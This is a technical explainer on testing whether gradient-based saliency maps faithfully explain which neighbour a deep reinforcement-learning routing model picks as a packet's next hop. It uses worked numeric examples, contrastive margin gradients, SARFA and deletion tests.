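# Testing whether saliency maps show what a deep routing model uses to choose next hops

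## What would a faithful saliency map of a next-hop choice show?

Routing moves data packets across a network from an origin to a destination. The two ends rarely have a direct link, so a packet travels in hops, each from one node (such as a router or radio) to a neighbouring node. The neighbour to which a node forwards a packet is the packet's next hop. Conventional protocols choose next hops using rules written by engineers, such as taking the path with the fewest hops. A deep routing model instead uses a neural network to score each neighbour, and the packet goes to the neighbour with the highest score.

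A deep routing model learns its rule for choosing next hops during training, and that rule is hard to read from the model's weights. A saliency map is one way to try to recover part of it. The map is a list of numbers, one per input, computed from the model's gradients, and people read each number as that input's importance. A map takes little computation and is easy to look at, but it can be wrong. Testing one requires knowing what a correct map would contain, which depends on how the model chooses the next hop.

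### How a deep routing model scores its neighbours

In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Routing in Wireless Networks* (2026), Manfredi, Wolfe and colleagues describe a model of this kind for multi-hop wireless networks. They trained it in a simulator on 64-node grids. After training, every node holds its own copy of the model with fixed weights, and the same model works on grids of other sizes and on the 23-node topology of GÉANT, a real network.

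The model learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. It outputs a Q-value, Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward expected from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. Here the state describes a packet waiting at a node v, and the action sends it to a particular neighbour u. The reward is 0 for delivery, −1 for each time step before delivery, and −1/(1 − γ) for a dropped packet, where γ is the discount factor. Manfredi and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so the reward for a drop is −100. If delivery takes ten more time steps, the discounted rewards add up to −(1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about −9.6. A high Q-value therefore means a short expected delay and a small risk of loss. Training fits the network's output to the reward from the packet's latest step plus the discounted best Q-value available at the node it reached.

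The network has a single output neuron, so each run gives the Q-value of one candidate. To choose a next hop, node v runs the network once for each neighbour it currently has a link to, and once for itself, because a packet may stay where it is. It then chooses the candidate with the highest Q-value, though during training it sometimes chooses a random candidate instead, to explore. The next-hop score is a more general term for the number a model gives a candidate, since not every routing model outputs Q-values. The score margin is the chosen neighbour's score minus the runner-up's.

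Each run takes the following inputs.

| Inputs | Number | Same for every candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| The packet's time-to-live, a counter that falls by one at each hop; at zero the network drops the packet | 1 | Yes |
| For the current node: distance to the destination in hops, queue length, length of the queue counting only packets for the same destination, and node degree (number of neighbours) | 4 | Yes |
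| Minimum, mean and maximum of those four quantities over the current node's neighbours | 12 | Yes |
| For the candidate: the same four quantities | 4 | No |

The paper doesn't give the total number of inputs, but its definitions add up to 21. Of these, 17 are shared inputs, meaning they have the same value for every candidate. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning for Routing in Wireless Networks* (2020), a preliminary version of the paper, also included the packet's place in the queue, which makes 18 shared inputs out of 22. The model rescales each value f to (f + 1)/(f_max + 1), where f_max is the largest value the quantity can take, so no input is ever zero. When the candidate is the current node, its four numbers repeat the current node's four.

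The number of shared inputs matters for any explanation of the choice, because shared inputs can affect it only by changing how much each candidate's own inputs count. If the score were a sum of two parts, one computed from the shared inputs and the other from the candidate's own four, the first part would be the same for every candidate and could never change the next hop. In a real neural network the two groups of inputs can interact, so shared inputs may still affect the choice. Manfredi and colleagues give a similar reason for including the neighbourhood summaries, which let the network compare a candidate with the candidates around it. For example, a queue of ten packets might count heavily against a neighbour when nearby queues average three packets, but hardly at all when they average thirty.

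Explaining why a neighbour's score is −9.6 is therefore different from explaining why the model chose that neighbour. When a packet is far from its destination, all the scores will be low, and the current node's distance from the destination may be the main reason. A map that ranks this distance highest can correctly explain the score without explaining why the model chose one neighbour over another. A faithful map of a next-hop choice has to explain that preference.

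### From gradients to saliency maps

The gradient of a function at a point is the list of its partial derivatives there. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when one input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For a routing model, the entry for a neighbour's queue length is the rate at which the score changes as that queue grows slightly.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this into an early form of saliency map for image classifiers. They started from a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the entries of the gradient. Their map is the absolute value of each entry,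 which takes one backward pass through the network to compute. They also read large entries as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most.

Many other methods have followed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the wider family, whose methods all produce a vector that distributes credit for one prediction among the input features. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six such methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods therefore often rank the inputs quite differently. Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement comes from hidden choices, such as what a method counts as the absence of a feature, and reveals little about the model. An operator with two conflicting maps of one routing decision still does not know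 which to act on.

A more basic limit is that the gradient is local. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that a gradient measures sensitivity to infinitesimal changes, while people usually want to know the effect of removing an input or changing it substantially. The gradient predicts that effect well only if the model is roughly linear over the whole range of the change, and ordinary training does nothing to make it so. In routing, people are seldom interested in small changes; they want to know about events such as a link failing or a queue filling up within seconds.

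### Faithful maps and plausible maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a position paper on language processing, is the usual reference for what makes an explanation correct. It separates two properties that earlier work had named but many researchers confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. The dangerous combination is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

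Two of their recommendations apply directly to routing. The first is to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether a map is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the map. Approval from a panel of network engineers therefore measures a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness. The second is to avoid grading explanations by whether they show the reasons a correct answer should rest on. If a model sends packets into a congested area for a bad reason, a faithful map will show that reason, and the map will look wrong to an engineer.

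Better performance by an explanation's users is also weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output.

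They also argue for asking how faithful a method is for a given model or region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. Every explanation simplifies, so somebody will eventually find an input on which any given method fails. For a router, a map might be reliable when several neighbours lie closer to the destination than the current node does, and unreliable when none does.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, who work on language models, have since proposed a stricter definition with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the importance scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone changes the inputs. The second, validity, requires the changed inputs to be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. The definition carries over to routing fairly easily. If a map implies that halving a neighbour's queue would raise its score by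 2, one can halve the queue, rerun the model and compare. The validity condition guards against altered inputs that describe a state no network could be in, where the model's response would be little evidence of how it normally behaves.

But nobody observes a model's reasoning directly, so passing one test doesn't establish that a saliency map is faithful. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it, and that the verdicts can therefore vary between tasks and models.

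### What an operator stands to lose

Network operators usually want an explanation because something has gone wrong or might. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), which covers learned control of mobile radio networks, reports that when operators cannot see why a controller acted, it is harder to find which component caused a fault, troubleshoot automated control loops, and ensure accountability after deployment. *SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific problem. Some mobile network controllers receive forecasts of quantities such as bandwidth as additional inputs, and operators cannot tell whether the forecasts guide the decisions or merely add complexity. A saliency map that is merely plausible does not help with either problem, because it will tend to confirm what the operator already expected.

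The clearest cases in networking come from traffic classifiers, which label traffic and do not route it. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, re-examined a published attack detector with an F1-score of 0.999 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They built a small decision tree to imitate the detector, and most of the tests at the top of the tree were on time-to-live. This was because the attacks in the dataset came from machines outside the test network and the harmless traffic from machines inside it, so their packets arrived with different time-to-live values. On about twelve hours of traffic from a university campus, the detector's average F1-score was 0.282, and it recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. The explanation was useful because it was, on this evidence, largely correct and also implausible, since no security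 engineer would have named time-to-live as the mark of an attack.

A second case from the same paper had the opposite result. For a classifier that separates VPN traffic from other traffic, the extracted tree reproduced every one of the model's decisions on the test set using only three of 784 bytes. Jacobs and colleagues then overwrote those three bytes in the VPN samples so that they resembled other traffic. If the tree had described the model's own computation, the model should have misclassified all of these samples, but its F1-score stayed at 0.955. The score fell only when they altered longer stretches of each sample, reaching 0.398 with the first 128 bytes changed. The three bytes were one shortcut among several, so the tree missed most of what the model could use even though it agreed with the model on every test case. Both cases used decision trees rather than gradient maps, so they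 cannot be used to estimate how often gradient maps fail. They do show that an operator can be misled by judging an explanation by how it looks or by how well it agrees with the model's outputs.

Training models so that their explanations look better does not seem to help either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (November 2026) tested models that could exploit a planted shortcut. It found that some training methods made explanations more plausible, but that this gain did not imply the models relied less on the shortcut.

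### A small network with a known rule

The distinction is easiest to see where the model's rule is fully known. Chen, Lin and Arora (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Stabilizing Near-Shortest Path Routing*, trained a much smaller next-hop model for networks in which every node knows its coordinates. It has four inputs: the distance to the destination and the node stretch of the current node v, and the same two quantities for the candidate neighbour u. Node stretch measures how much of a detour a node represents. For origin O and destination D it is

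ns(O, D, u) = (d(O, u) + d(u, D)) / d(O, D),

where d is straight-line distance. A node on the straight line between O and D has a stretch of 1, and nodes of equal stretch lie on an ellipse around that line.

Chen and colleagues then approximated the trained network with a two-part formula, Equation 6 in their paper. The score z of neighbour u is

z = −0.01 d(v, D) − 0.02 ns(O, D, u) − 0.01 d(u, D) − 0.06, if d(u, D) < 1.02 d(v, D) + 0.57 ns(O, D, u) − 0.69;

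z = 0.03 d(v, D) − 0.04 d(u, D) − 0.15, otherwise.

The first line applies, roughly, to neighbours that bring the packet closer to its destination, and it favours a short remaining distance and a small detour. The second line applies to the other neighbours and depends only on the remaining distance. In what follows, the formula itself is the model, so its whole computation is known and any saliency map of it can be checked. How well the formula matches the trained network is a separate question.

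In this example, the destination D is at (0, 0), the origin O is at (6, 0) and the packet is at node v = (3, 2). Distances are in radio ranges, so two nodes can communicate if they are at most 1 apart. This unit is an assumption, but it fits the paper's plot of the formula, where the current node is at a distance of 4. Node v is 3.606 from D and has two neighbours, A at (2.1, 2.1) and B at (2.9, 1.05). Both neighbours meet the condition for the first line.

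| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to destination | 2.970 | 3.084 |
| Node stretch | 1.233 | 1.060 |
| Term from the current node's distance | −0.03606 | −0.03606 |
| Term from the neighbour's stretch | −0.02466 | −0.02119 |
| Term from the neighbour's distance | −0.02970 | −0.03084 |
| Constant | −0.06000 | −0.06000 |
| Next-hop score | −0.1504 | −0.1481 |

B has the higher score by 0.0023, so the packet goes to B. Greedy forwarding, the classic rule that sends a packet to the neighbour nearest the destination, would have chosen A.

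A faithful map of this choice should agree with the table. The neighbour's stretch favours B by 0.00347 and its distance favours A by 0.00114, and the difference between the two is the margin. The current node's distance contributes more to each score than either of the neighbour's inputs, but it contributes the same amount to both scores and so accounts for none of the margin. The current node's stretch does not appear in the formula, so it has zero importance for both the scores and the choice, and a map that gives it any weight is wrong.

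These figures hold only while both neighbours stay on the first line. For this current node, a neighbour just past the boundary scores about 0.032 less than one just inside it, a drop about fourteen times the margin. A gradient taken at A or B does not reflect that drop. The current node's distance also stops cancelling when the neighbours are on different lines, because its weight is −0.01 on the first line and 0.03 on the second.

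Distance to the destination counted against B, so a map that named it as the main reason for choosing B would be wrong. An operator might still find the map plausible, because geographic routing has traditionally relied on that distance, and trusting it could lead the operator to miss a fault. If a faulty record swapped the origin's coordinates, placing it at (0, 6) instead of (6, 0), B's stretch would rise from 1.060 to 1.470 while A's stayed the same, and the packet would go to A by a margin of 0.0059. Both neighbours' distances to the destination would be unchanged and correct. An operator who trusted the map would check those distances, find nothing wrong, and have no reason to look at the origin's coordinates.

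## Which output and which gradient should the map use?

Drawing a gradient map requires choosing which output to differentiate, such as the winning next hop's score or the score margin, and how to convert the derivatives into importance values. Either choice can change which input ranks as most important, even for the same model and packet.

### Three formulas

Let F be the output to explain and x₁, …, xₙ the model's inputs. Most gradient maps use one of these formulas for the importance of input i.

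| Method | Importance of input i |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα |

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method needs a second set of inputs x′, called the baseline, which represents the absence of whatever the inputs x describe. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ (α = 0) to x (α = 1). In practice, programs estimate this average using 20 to 300 points on the line.

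The resulting numbers add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output between the baseline and the input. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, F changes at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ over all inputs, and integrating that rate from x′ to x gives the total change. Gradient times input is a shortcut that sets the baseline to zero and uses only the gradient at x. Sarpong and Commey note that it is complete only when the model is linear.

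The plain gradient measures something different from the other two. An early paper on the difference, *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), calls the plain gradient a local method, because it describes the effect of tiny changes around the present input, and the other two global methods, because they divide up an output difference. In the paper's example, the two kinds of method rank the inputs differently and both are correct. The example models future capital as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if an investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the capital comes from the first.

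The same reversal occurs in the running example. The plain gradient of B's score is −0.01 for v's distance to the destination, −0.02 for B's stretch and −0.01 for B's distance, so B's stretch ranks first. Gradient times input gives −0.0361, −0.0212 and −0.0308, which puts v's distance first and B's stretch last of the three.

Units account for part of this. If someone measured distances in thousandths of a radio range, the two distance gradients would shrink from −0.01 to −0.00001, but their products with the inputs would stay the same. A plain gradient is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of each input. The wireless model of Manfredi and colleagues rescales its inputs, so a gradient of −0.5 for a queue that can hold 99 packets means that each additional packet lowers the output by about 0.005.

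Saturation is a more serious problem for the plain gradient. It occurs when the output is flat around the current input, for example because units inside the network have reached a range where their outputs stop changing. A ReLU, the most common unit, outputs zero for every negative input, and a sigmoid unit levels off at both ends. Suppose a neighbour's score drops by 0.5 for each of the first ten packets in its queue and doesn't change for any packet beyond that. At thirty packets the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give the queue no importance, although it has lowered the neighbour's score by 5. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from a baseline, here an empty queue, to the current input. The gradient is −0.5 over the first third of the line and 0 over the rest, and multiplying the average by thirty packets gives −5. Sundararajan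 and colleagues used a one-input function of the same shape to argue that plain gradients are unfit for assigning credit. Zero is still the right answer for an operator deciding whether to drain two packets from the queue, because the score would be the same at 28 packets as at thirty.

### From the score to the margin

Sundararajan and colleagues considered completeness most important when a model's numeric score is itself used, as in setting an insurance premium, and less important when the score is used only to pick the top label. A router uses its scores only to pick the top candidate, so explaining the score margin matters more than fully accounting for B's score.

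Write s for the shared inputs, b for the winner's own inputs, a for the runner-up's, and Q for the scoring function. The margin is

M(s, a, b) = Q(s, b) − Q(s, a),

and its gradient has three parts:

- for the shared inputs, ∂Q(s, b)/∂s − ∂Q(s, a)/∂s;
- for the winner's own inputs, ∂Q(s, b)/∂b;
- for the runner-up's own inputs, −∂Q(s, a)/∂a.

A map of the margin has more entries than a map of one score because the runner-up's inputs are also part of the explanation. In the running example, the margin map has six entries.

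| Input | Margin gradient | Margin gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| v's distance | 0 | 0 |
| v's stretch | 0 | 0 |
| B's stretch | −0.02 | −0.0212 |
| A's stretch | +0.02 | +0.0247 |
| B's distance | −0.01 | −0.0308 |
| A's distance | +0.01 | +0.0297 |

The entries for v's distance and stretch are zero, as they should be. Adding the others in pairs gives +0.0035 from stretch and −0.0011 from distance, which matches the split already worked out from the formula.

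If a routing model scores candidates one at a time, one can get the same split more simply by running integrated gradients on Q, the function that scores both A and B, with B's inputs as x and A's inputs as the baseline. Each shared input has the same value at both ends of the line, so its importance is exactly zero, and by completeness the remaining entries add up to the margin. In the running example, this gives +0.0035 and −0.0011 directly. However, the shared inputs get zero importance whatever the model does with them, so this method can't show how they affect the comparison.

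Taking differences also removes a defect of gradient times input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that computed the same function from images whose pixel values differed by a constant. The plain gradients were identical, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps. The same problem can arise with node stretch, because it is never below 1 and an engineer could feed the model stretch minus 1 instead. If the formula's constant were adjusted to compensate, every score would stay the same, but the entry for B's stretch would change from −0.0212 to −0.0012. A's entry would change by the same amount, so stretch would still favour B by 0.0035.

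Work on language models and image classifiers has used the same construction. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) takes the gradient of the difference between the model's output for the next word and its output for a chosen alternative, or foil. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) applied integrated gradients to the margin between two classes in an image classifier. They measured the importance of visual concepts, which they extracted from the network, rather than of single pixels. For beagle against English foxhound, several concepts raised both scores, so their effects partly cancelled in the margin. One concept that ranked high for "beagle" mattered much less for telling the two breeds apart, and another favoured the foxhound.

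They then removed concepts and measured the margin. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the concepts that the contrastive map ranked highest moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing randomly chosen concepts did. The advantage over an ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival. The paper cautions against relying on the exact size of the scores, because its concepts reconstruct the network's activity only approximately. The result supports explaining the margin when the question is about a choice, but it comes from images, where all the classes share every input.

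### Adding the same term to every score

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) gives a general argument against explaining one score. Softmax turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the same function g(x) is added to every score, the factor e^g(x) cancels in the division, so the probabilities, training loss and decisions stay the same. But every score's gradient changes by the gradient of g. Since g can be any function, one could give a classifier almost any saliency map without changing its predictions. The paper concludes that the gradients of individual scores are "meaningless on their own".

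The argument is weaker in routing, for two reasons. First, a model like that of Manfredi and colleagues scores one candidate per run, so a term common to all candidates can depend only on the shared inputs. It can distort the entries for those 17 inputs but not the entries for the candidate's own four. Second, training limits the common term. Adding an arbitrary function to every score leaves a softmax classifier's loss unchanged, but Q-learning fits each score to actual rewards, so the addition would worsen the fit. The shared part of a Q-value's gradient therefore carries information about how long delivery will take from the current node, but little about which neighbour is better.

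Adding a common term to every score does not change the margin gradient, because subtraction removes the term, but other changes can alter the gradient without altering any choice. For example, multiplying every score in the running example by 1 + d(v, D) keeps the candidates in the same order at every node, because the factor is positive, but it changes the margin gradient for v's distance from zero to 0.0023. The margin gradient explains the size of the winner's lead, and models with different leads can make identical choices.

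Srinivas and Fleuret also show that a small, high-frequency oscillation can dominate a gradient. They add ε sin(mx) to a classifier's loss, and the same method works equally well on a routing score. Suppose we add 0.0001 sin(1000 d(u, D)) to the score of each neighbour u. No score changes by more than 0.0001, so B still scores higher than A, but the gradient for a neighbour's distance can change by as much as 0.1, ten times its original size. This example is artificial, but training doesn't guarantee that a network is free of smaller oscillations.

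### When an input with zero margin gradient changes the next hop

In the running example, v's distance affects the choice even though its margin gradient is zero. We can see this by moving v from (3, 2) to (2.50, 1.66) and leaving everything else where it is. Both neighbours are still within range and their inputs are unchanged, but v's distance to the destination falls from 3.606 to 3.0.

B, at 3.084, is now farther from the destination than v is. To stay on the first line of the formula, B's distance would have to be below 2.975, so B falls under the second line, while A remains on the first. A scores −0.144 and B scores −0.183. The packet now goes to A, by a margin about seventeen times the one B had before. (The move changes v's stretch too, but the formula doesn't use it.)

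The original gradient was correct for small changes. While v's distance stays above 3.108, changing it does not affect the margin. Between 3.108 and 2.899, the neighbours are on different lines, and the size of the margin gradient is 0.04. Below 2.899, both are on the second line and the gradient is zero again, but now A leads by 0.0046. Maps sampled above and below this range would therefore both show zero importance for v's distance, even though a different neighbour leads in each.

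Integrated gradients doesn't solve this problem, even though it covers the whole straight path between two states. With the moved node as the baseline and the original node as the input, the output to explain is B's lead over A, which rises from −0.0390 to +0.0023. v's distance is the only input responsible for this change of 0.0413, but integrated gradients attributes only 0.0043 to it, about a tenth. The other 0.0370 is the jump in B's score at the boundary between the two lines, where there is no derivative to integrate. The completeness theorem of Sundararajan and colleagues requires a continuous output, which this formula doesn't have.

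A neural network built from the usual units is continuous, so completeness does hold for it. Chen and colleagues plotted their trained network's scores and found two nearly flat planes separated by a transition, which the formula simplifies to a sudden jump. Integrated gradients can account for a steep transition only if some of the points it samples fall on the slope. With 20 points between the two positions of v, neighbouring points would be about 0.03 radio ranges apart, and a narrower slope could fall between them. Comparing the sum of the importance numbers with the actual change in the margin would reveal the omission.

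### Additive effects and interactions

Shared inputs cancel for every pair of candidates only if the score is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the candidate. Chen and colleagues relied on this when they looked for a simple rule to rank neighbours. They set the weights for the current node v's own distance and stretch to zero, and their linear rule was −0.875 d(u, D) − 0.277 ns(O, D, u). In the formula that approximates the network they later trained, however, v's distance helps decide which line applies to each neighbour, so it interacts with the neighbour's own inputs.

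Some interactions are smooth, and the margin gradient does reflect these. In the earlier example, a ten-packet queue counts for more when nearby queues are short. A toy score with this property is −h − q/m, where h is the neighbour's distance to the destination in hops, q is its queue length and m, a shared input, is the average queue length among all of v's neighbours. Neighbour B is 3 hops away with 10 packets waiting, and neighbour A is 4 hops away with 2. B's score exceeds A's by 1 − 8/m, so B wins by 0.73 when the average queue is 30 packets, and A wins by 1.67 when it is 3.

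At an average of 30 packets, the margin gradient for m is 8/m², or about 0.009 per packet. A fall of 22 packets, to 8, is enough for A to draw level. If the gradient stayed constant, the average would have to fall by more than 80 packets before A won, which is impossible from 30. The gradient therefore detects the interaction but understates the effect of a realistic change.

There is also no single correct way to divide the credit for an interaction. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each input ½ if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives everything to the second input if the baseline is (1, 0). Both answers are correct for their baselines. Ancona and colleagues proved a related limit for the methods they compared, including gradient times input and integrated gradients. Unless the model behaves linearly, none of these methods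 can correctly predict the effect of setting a group of inputs to zero for every possible group, because one number per input can't represent an effect that depends on two inputs together.

### More than two candidates

A node usually has more than two neighbours, so a map of the choice must also define what the chosen neighbour's score is compared with. For image classifiers, *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) considers subtracting the highest score among the other classes, the average of their scores, or their log-sum-exp, a smooth compromise that gives higher scores more weight.

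Comparing B with the runner-up and comparing it with the average of the other neighbours can give different gradients for shared inputs. Suppose v is back at (3, 2) and has a third neighbour, C, at (3.9, 2), on the far side of v from the destination. C falls under the second line and scores −0.217, well behind the others. The gradient of B's lead over the runner-up, A, with respect to v's distance is still zero. For B's lead over the average of A and C, it is −0.02, as large as the entry for B's stretch, even though C has no realistic chance of getting the packet. Piland and colleagues recommend the average when there are many classes with widely spread scores, because the maximum makes their maps noisier. With only a few neighbours, the runner-up is the better default for explaining a next hop, though it leaves out any third candidate that a larger change would bring into the lead.

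The log-sum-exp barely helps here. It weights rivals by the exponentials of their scores, and the scores of A and C are so close that their weights are 0.52 and 0.48. With Q-values several units apart, it would put nearly all the weight on the runner-up. The result depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on the model's choices.

Another option is to apply softmax to the scores and differentiate the winner's probability p. A reproducibility review of *Why Not Other Classes* (2025) concludes that this gives a more relevant contrastive explanation than starting from the raw score. With two candidates, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the margin gradient, so both rank the inputs the same way. But p(1 − p) shrinks quickly as the margin grows, to about 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so the whole map fades when the model most strongly favors one candidate. *A Backdoor-based Explainable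 AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient-based methods varied considerably between scores and probabilities, and that papers often don't say clearly which they explain.

### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem for game-playing agents without using gradients. Its method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), changes one feature of the state at a time and reruns the agent. In one of the paper's chess positions, the agent plays a bishop move that traps two enemy pieces. The white queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it sharply lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods marked it as important. The queen's role is like that of v's distance in B's score.

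SARFA first applies softmax to the Q-values and measures how much the chosen action's probability falls when the feature changes. This fall, Δp, is close to zero for the queen, because its removal hurts all moves about equally. The authors call this property specificity. The next step concerns what they call relevance. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies softmax to the others, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between their probabilities before and after the change, a measure of how far the other actions have shifted relative to one another. It converts D into a similarity K = 1/(1 + D), and the feature's importance is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

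S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

In the running example with its original two neighbours, SARFA gives v's distance a score of zero for any move that keeps v more than 3.108 from the destination. The move to (2.50, 1.66) lowers B's probability from 0.501 to 0.490. With only one other candidate, D is 0 and K is 1, so S is about 0.02. SARFA can thus find an effect that the margin gradient misses, if the change is large enough to trigger that effect. S is small even though the next hop changed, because softmax gives nearly equal probabilities to neighbours whose scores differ by only 0.04.

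Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people solve chess puzzles. Forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 worked on fifteen puzzles. They solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, and 41% and 25% with maps from the two earlier methods. The paper nonetheless describes the method that scored 25% as marginally better than no map. SARFA's maps therefore helped players, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this is weak evidence that the maps are faithful.

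The relevance step may also be wrong for routing. In the same chess position, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't change the value of the chosen move, so SARFA downgrades the pawn as irrelevant. The network equivalent is a full queue at A that makes the model choose B. Emptying the queue would raise A's score and leave B's unchanged. With three or more candidates, it would also change the relative scores of the candidates other than B, so SARFA would reduce the queue's importance. An operator asking why traffic has moved to B would want A's queue near the top of the map. The margin gradient keeps it there when A is the runner-up and the queue's effect on the score has not saturated.

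## How do deletion tests work on routing inputs?

A deletion test checks a saliency map by replacing inputs in the order the map ranks them, starting with the highest, and rerunning the model after each replacement. If the top-ranked inputs are the ones the model used to choose a next hop, replacing them should change that choice sooner than replacing inputs at random.

The best-known deletion test comes from image classification. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) set an image's pixels to a constant value, starting with those the map ranked highest, and tracked the probability the classifier gave its original answer. They counted a steep fall in the map's favour. They argued, as Jacovi and Goldberg later did, for keeping human judgement out of such tests.

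There appears to be no published deletion test of gradient maps for a next-hop model. The methods and results below come from image, text and tabular models. Routing adds complications because each choice depends on several runs of the model and many inputs overlap.

### The procedure

A routing decision has more inputs than a single run of the model. In the wireless model of Manfredi and colleagues, each run takes 21 inputs, but a decision at a node with four neighbours has 33 distinct inputs: 17 shared ones and four for each neighbour. The option of keeping the packet adds no inputs. A deletion test of such decisions has seven steps.

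1. Run the trained model in a simulator, with random exploration switched off, and save a sample of decisions with every candidate's inputs and scores.
2. Compute the map for each decision and rank the inputs by how strongly they favour the chosen neighbour.
3. Replace the top-ranked input. A shared input has to change in every candidate's run, while a neighbour's own input changes only in that neighbour's run.
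4. Rescore every candidate. Rescoring only the winner would miss any change that helps a rival, such as emptying the runner-up's queue.
5. Record the new next hop and the new score margin, which is now the original choice's score minus the best score among the other candidates. A negative margin means that the next hop has changed.
6. Keep that replacement in place and repeat steps 3 to 5 with the next input, until no original values remain.
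7. Repeat the whole sequence with the inputs in several random orders, and once in the reverse of the map's order.

Each replacement requires five new scores, one for each of the four neighbours and one for keeping the packet, so one complete order takes 165 runs of the network.

The random orders in step 7 show how fast the margin falls when the deletion order ignores the map. Some models change their output after almost any alteration, and for those models a steep curve is not evidence that the map is accurate. The reversed order should lower the margin more slowly than the random orders. If it lowers the margin about as fast as the map's own order, the ranking contains little information.

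### Exchanging values between two neighbours

The two-neighbour example from earlier is small enough to test by hand. Node v sends its packet to B, which scores −0.1481, rather than to A, which scores −0.1504. A convenient replacement for each of B's inputs is the value that A has. If B takes A's stretch of 1.233 and keeps everything else, its score becomes

−0.03606 − 0.02466 − 0.03084 − 0.06 = −0.1516.

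This is below A's score, so the packet goes to A. The other rows follow in the same way.

| Values B takes from A | B's score | B's margin over A | Next hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1481 | +0.0023 | B |
| Stretch | −0.1516 | −0.0011 | A |
| Distance to destination | −0.1469 | +0.0035 | B |
| Both | −0.1504 | 0 | Tie |

The margin gradient predicts the effect of each single exchange exactly, because B stays on the first line of the formula that Chen and colleagues published. The gradient's entry for B's stretch is −0.02, and the stretch rises by 0.174, so the margin should fall by 0.0035. Its entry for B's distance is −0.01, and the distance falls by 0.114, so the margin should rise by 0.0011. Both exchanges create possible inputs, since nodes at about (2.24, 2.12) and (2.78, 1.05) would have exactly these values and would be within range of v.

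A map that ranked B's distance as the main reason for choosing B would fail this test, because replacing that distance increases B's lead. The test can also be unfair to a map. Margin gradient times input ranks B's distance above B's stretch, but its entries describe the effect of changing inputs to zero, while the test replaces B's inputs with A's values. Multiplying each entry of the margin gradient by the change made in the test gives a ranking that matches the test.

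### Curves and formulas

Most published measures use the same two sequences of margins. Let M be the margin, x the original inputs of a decision and x′ their replacements, with all n inputs ranked by the saliency map. D_k is the margin after replacing the top k inputs, and I_k is the margin after replacing every input except the top k.

| Measure | Formula | Question | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
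| Deletion curve | D_0, D_1, …, D_n | How soon does the margin fall as the top-ranked inputs go? | Early fall |
| Insertion curve | I_0, I_1, …, I_n | How soon does the margin recover as the top-ranked inputs return? | Early rise |
| Comprehensiveness | D_0 − D_k | How much of the margin disappears without the top k inputs? | High |
| Sufficiency | D_0 − I_k | How much of the margin disappears with only the top k inputs? | Low |
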